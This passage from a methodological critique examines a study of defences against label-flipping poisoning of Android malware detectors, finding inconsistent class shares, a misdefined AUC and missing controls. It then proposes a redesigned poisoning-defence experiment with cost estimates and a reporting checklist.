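| Nearest-neighbor relabeling | 10.78% | 4.95% | 39.10% |
| GAN | 11.11% | 48.95% | 87.35% |
| LSD | 6.62% | 2.17% | 10.20% |
| CSD | 2.53% | 1.44% | 2.00% |

The appendix reports accuracy and false positive rates, which match the tests with 300 features. The CNN's results for API calls follow, with accuracy first.

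| | Drebin | Contagio | Genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5%; 2.7% | 98.0%; 12.9% | 99.5%; 2.9% |
| Poisoned, no defense | 83.4%; 28.1% | 75.6%; 12.3% | 72.1%; 54.2% |
| Nearest-neighbor relabeling | 82.7%; 30.9% | 78.1%; 10.0% | 73.3%; 53.1% |
| GAN | 83.3%; 29.1% | 80.4%; 7.8% | 73.2%; 53.4% |
| LSD | 91.3%; 17.0% | 88.9%; 10.6% | 84.8%; 85.5% |
| CSD | 97.8%; 2.5% | 98.0%; 15.5% | 99.0%; 5.9% |

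On Drebin, CSD recovers 96% of the lost accuracy and LSD 53%, while nearest-neighbor relabeling makes the detector slightly worse. CSD is more accurate than nearest-neighbor relabeling in all nine combinations of dataset and feature type, by 0.8 to 27.2 percentage points. The nine results are not independent, because Drebin contains Genome's malware and the three feature types describe the same apps.

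The study does several things well. It includes both a clean and an undefended model, which many later papers leave out. It reports missed malware and false alarms separately, so readers can see that LSD raised accuracy on Genome by 13 points while flagging 86% of benign apps as malware. It also reports running times. On Drebin's API calls, nearest-neighbor relabeling took 10 seconds, CSD 22, the GAN defense 94 and LSD 124. *Mitigating Label Flipping Attacks in Malicious URL Detectors Using Ensemble Trees* (2024) calls both LSD and CSD slow, but these times support that only for LSD.

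### A test set made mostly of malware

The tables also reveal something that the study doesn't mention. If *m* is the share of malware in the test set, then

error rate = *m* × miss rate + (1 − *m*) × false positive rate.

With 300 API features on Drebin, the poisoned model's error rate is 16.58%, its miss rate 12.43% and its false positive rate 28.08%. These rates are consistent only if the malware share, *m*, is about 73%, and the figures for nearest-neighbor relabeling, LSD and CSD imply the same share. Yet malware makes up less than 5% of Drebin. The same calculation gives a malware share of about 93% for Genome and about 90% for Contagio, although the stated counts for Contagio imply 42%.

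Swapping the two classes doesn't explain it, because Contagio would then be 90% benign instead of 58%. The team probably tested on an undescribed subset of the apps. The released code may not settle the matter either, because Shojafar, a coauthor of the study, tells users in the README to obtain, preprocess and clean the datasets themselves.

Because most of the test apps are malware, accuracy barely reflects false alarms. On the Genome test, a program that flagged every app would be about 93% accurate, compared with 84.8% for LSD. On Drebin, about 94% of the LSD-defended detector's alarms are correct. If only 10% of the apps were malware, 38% would be correct at the same detection and false positive rates.

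Even without an attack, the Drebin detector with selected intent features flagged 86% of the benign apps. With CSD, it missed only 0.54% of the malware but still flagged 86% of the benign apps, so it could hardly distinguish malware from benign apps.

### An "AUC" that ignores missed malware

The metric that Taheri and colleagues call AUC is not the area under the ROC curve. Their formula is

½ × (TP / (TP + FP) + TN / (TN + FP)),

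the average of precision and the true negative rate. It isn't just a misprint, because with 73% malware this formula reproduces the published values for Drebin's API calls, such as 80.8% for the poisoned model and 98.3% for CSD.

The formula leaves out false negatives, so a detector that flagged a single malicious app and nothing else would score 100%, however much malware it missed. On Contagio with all the intent features, the undefended detector missed 46% of the malware but scored 95.9%, higher than the CSD-defended one, which missed 1.8% and scored 93.2%. The study's miss rates and false positive rates are better figures to cite than this score.

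### One result for each condition

Neither version reports the number of runs or any measure of spread. It is unclear whether the defenses were compared on the same random split. Differences of ten points or more on Drebin are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but CSD's 0.8-point lead on Genome's intents could be.

The appendix repeats the comparison with five types of classifier, but these shouldn't count as five confirmations until somebody reruns the code, because some of their results differ by a constant amount. For Genome's permission features, the random forest is exactly 0.15 points more accurate than the CNN on clean data, under attack, and after nearest-neighbor relabeling, LSD and CSD. In the same five rows, the decision tree is exactly 0.66 points less accurate than the CNN. Separately trained models would normally react to poison at least slightly differently, and the study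 doesn't explain the constant gaps.

### The missing model

The most serious gap is that the study doesn't test a detector trained on the validation files alone. LSD and CSD learn from unpoisoned labels for 20% of the data, or one for every three training files. Nearest-neighbor relabeling uses only the poisoned training set, although the method's designers used trusted data to choose *k*. The study doesn't report its *k* or threshold for this method.

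LSD and CSD had 23,701 trusted labels on Drebin, if the stated size of 118,505 apps is right. By comparison, *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), which studies image classifiers, assumes 250 clean examples. A developer with tens of thousands of verified apps might be wise to discard the poisoned data.

CSD's accuracy on Drebin's API calls is within 0.6 points of the clean model's, and a network trained on a third as much clean data could plausibly come that close. The study therefore shows that trusted labels help a great deal, which is unsurprising, but it doesn't show whether voting or clustering adds anything to them. Zhu and colleagues found that in language tasks such methods often add nothing.

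### A redesigned experiment

The redesign still tests whether a defense can repair a detector trained on false labels, but adds the missing controls. It uses Windows files because no open Android dataset has both many recent malware samples and ready-made API and permission features.

| Part | Choice | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Windows files from EMBER2024; SOREL-20M | 2 |
| Detectors | Linear, tree-based, small neural network | 3 |
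| Poisoning conditions | None; silhouette flips of 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 labels; backdoor with 100, 300 and 1,000 added files | 7 |
| Arms | No defense, nearest-neighbor relabeling, CSD, isolation forest | 4 |
| Runs | New training files, trusted files, poison and random seed each time | 10 |

The main metric is the detection rate for the label-flipping attack and the attack success rate for the backdoor attack. The experimenter can build the backdoor with the less conspicuous trigger values that Utomo and colleagues tested. Isolation forest found only some of the samples poisoned with those values, and retraining on the filtered data would show whether removing those samples helps. This backdoor alters only feature vectors, so the results wouldn't show what an attacker could build.

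Isolation forest replaces LSD, which was less accurate than CSD in all nine comparisons and took nearly six times as long on Drebin's API calls. Isolation forest also doesn't depend on finding false labels, which matters because a clean-label backdoor has none.

The experiment then runs in this order:

1. Remove near-duplicates and sort each dataset by date. Reserve the latest files for testing, including at least 100,000 benign ones, so that a false positive rate of 0.1% is measurable.
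2. For each run, draw 100,000 training files and 1,000 trusted files from the older part. Check the trusted labels by rescanning and, as far as possible, by hand.
3. Rank the training files by silhouette and flip the lowest first, so that each larger set of flips contains the smaller ones. Record how many flips go in each direction.
4. Add the trusted files to the training data in every arm, including the one with no defense. All arms then have the same information.
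5. Give every method 20 attempts at finding good settings. Use random label flips for this, because the main test doesn't include them, and hold back 200 trusted files to score the attempts.
6. Set each detector's threshold on 10,000 separate benign files from verified publishers, aiming for a 1% false positive rate. No method may use these files for anything else.
7. Train all the detectors and test them once on the later files.

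A detector trained only on the trusted files goes through the same steps. It doesn't depend on the poison, so it only has to be trained once for each combination of dataset, detector and run. Oracle retraining has to be repeated for each of the six poisoned conditions.

The experimenter should specify the main comparison before the first run. Here, it compares the detection rates of CSD and the trusted-set-only model, for the tree-based detector with 3,000 flipped labels, and CSD must have the higher rate on both datasets. By the earlier formula for the number of runs, ten runs have an 80% chance of detecting a difference about as large as the standard deviation of the paired differences. If a pilot shows that this difference is larger than the smallest one that matters, the main comparison needs more runs.

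### What it costs and what to cut

The main grid has 2 × 3 × 7 × 4 × 10 = 1,680 trainings. The trusted-set-only models add 2 × 3 × 10 = 60, and oracle retraining adds 2 × 3 × 6 × 10 = 360. At two minutes each, these 2,100 trainings take 70 hours.

This total excludes the search for settings, which adds 600 trainings, or 20 hours, if each of the four arms and the trusted-set-only model gets 20 attempts on every dataset and detector. A defense that trains several models each time would also increase the total. For example, replacing isolation forest with the defense that groups files by loss, which needs about 17 trainings, could add as much as 224 hours.

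Three follow-up tests of the best defense should come after the main results:

- Random removal of as many files as the defense removed or relabeled, for both attacks at the middle rate.
- An attack adapted to the defense, with and without the defense in place.
- Five wrong labels among the 1,000 trusted files, for the defense and for the trusted-set-only model.

Each of these takes 120 trainings, so together they add 12 hours.

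If 70 hours is too much, the experimenter can make these cuts to the 2,100 trainings, in this order:

| Cut | Trainings left | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,100 | 70 |
| Oracle retraining for the backdoor | 1,920 | 64 |
| The lowest rate of each attack | 1,380 | 46 |
| One of the three detectors | 920 | 31 |

The first cut loses almost no information, because deleting the added backdoor files restores the clean training set. The second loses some detail about where each attack starts to work. The third loses more, because a defense may suit one type of detector and not another. The tree-based model should stay because the main comparison uses it.

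Cutting the number of runs is a worse way to save time. Three runs instead of ten would take 70% less time, but the confidence intervals would be about three and a half times as wide. The new experiment should also keep the unpoisoned condition and the trusted-set-only models, because leaving them out would repeat the main fault of the old one.

### A reporting checklist

*TARE* (2026), an audit of backdoor-defense research, evaluates each paper on three points: how much the defense reduces ordinary accuracy, whether anyone applied it to a model that was never poisoned, and how much clean data it needs and whether the researchers varied that amount. The checklist below includes these points. The AndroVenom study by Lan and colleagues, which reports absolute numbers of poisoned apps and detection rates at fixed false positive rates, is a good model for several of the other items. The last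 column applies the checklist to the study examined here.

| Item | What to report | Taheri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Goal, control over labels and files, knowledge | Stated knowledge doesn't fit the attack |
| Files | Malicious and benign counts in each part of the split; duplicates; overlap between datasets | Dataset totals only; implied class shares don't match |
| Labels | Source, date, threshold, estimated error rate | No |
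| Split | Cutoff dates, or the reason for a random split | Random, no reason |
| Poison | Number of files, share of the final training set, direction of flips, dates | No |
| Trusted data | Number of files, which methods use them and for what, effect of a few wrong labels | 20% of the data, for LSD and CSD; no test with wrong labels |
| Control models | Clean, poisoned, defense on clean data, oracle, trusted set alone, random removal | Clean and poisoned only |
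| Tuning | Settings, number of attempts and selection rule for every method | Partial; no *k* for the rival |
| Threshold | Files used to set it; target and measured false positive rates | Measured rates only |
| Ordinary performance | True and false positives and negatives for every model | Rates, no counts |
| Effect of the attack | Main metric chosen in advance; clean-model baseline; recovery | Several metrics, no recovery |
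| Uncertainty | Number of runs, what varied, every result, interval for paired differences | No |
| Adaptive attack | Attacker's knowledge, time spent, strength without the defense | No |
| Cost | Hardware, time for every step, failed runs | Hardware and times |
| Materials | Code, file hashes, random seeds, list of poisoned samples | Code |
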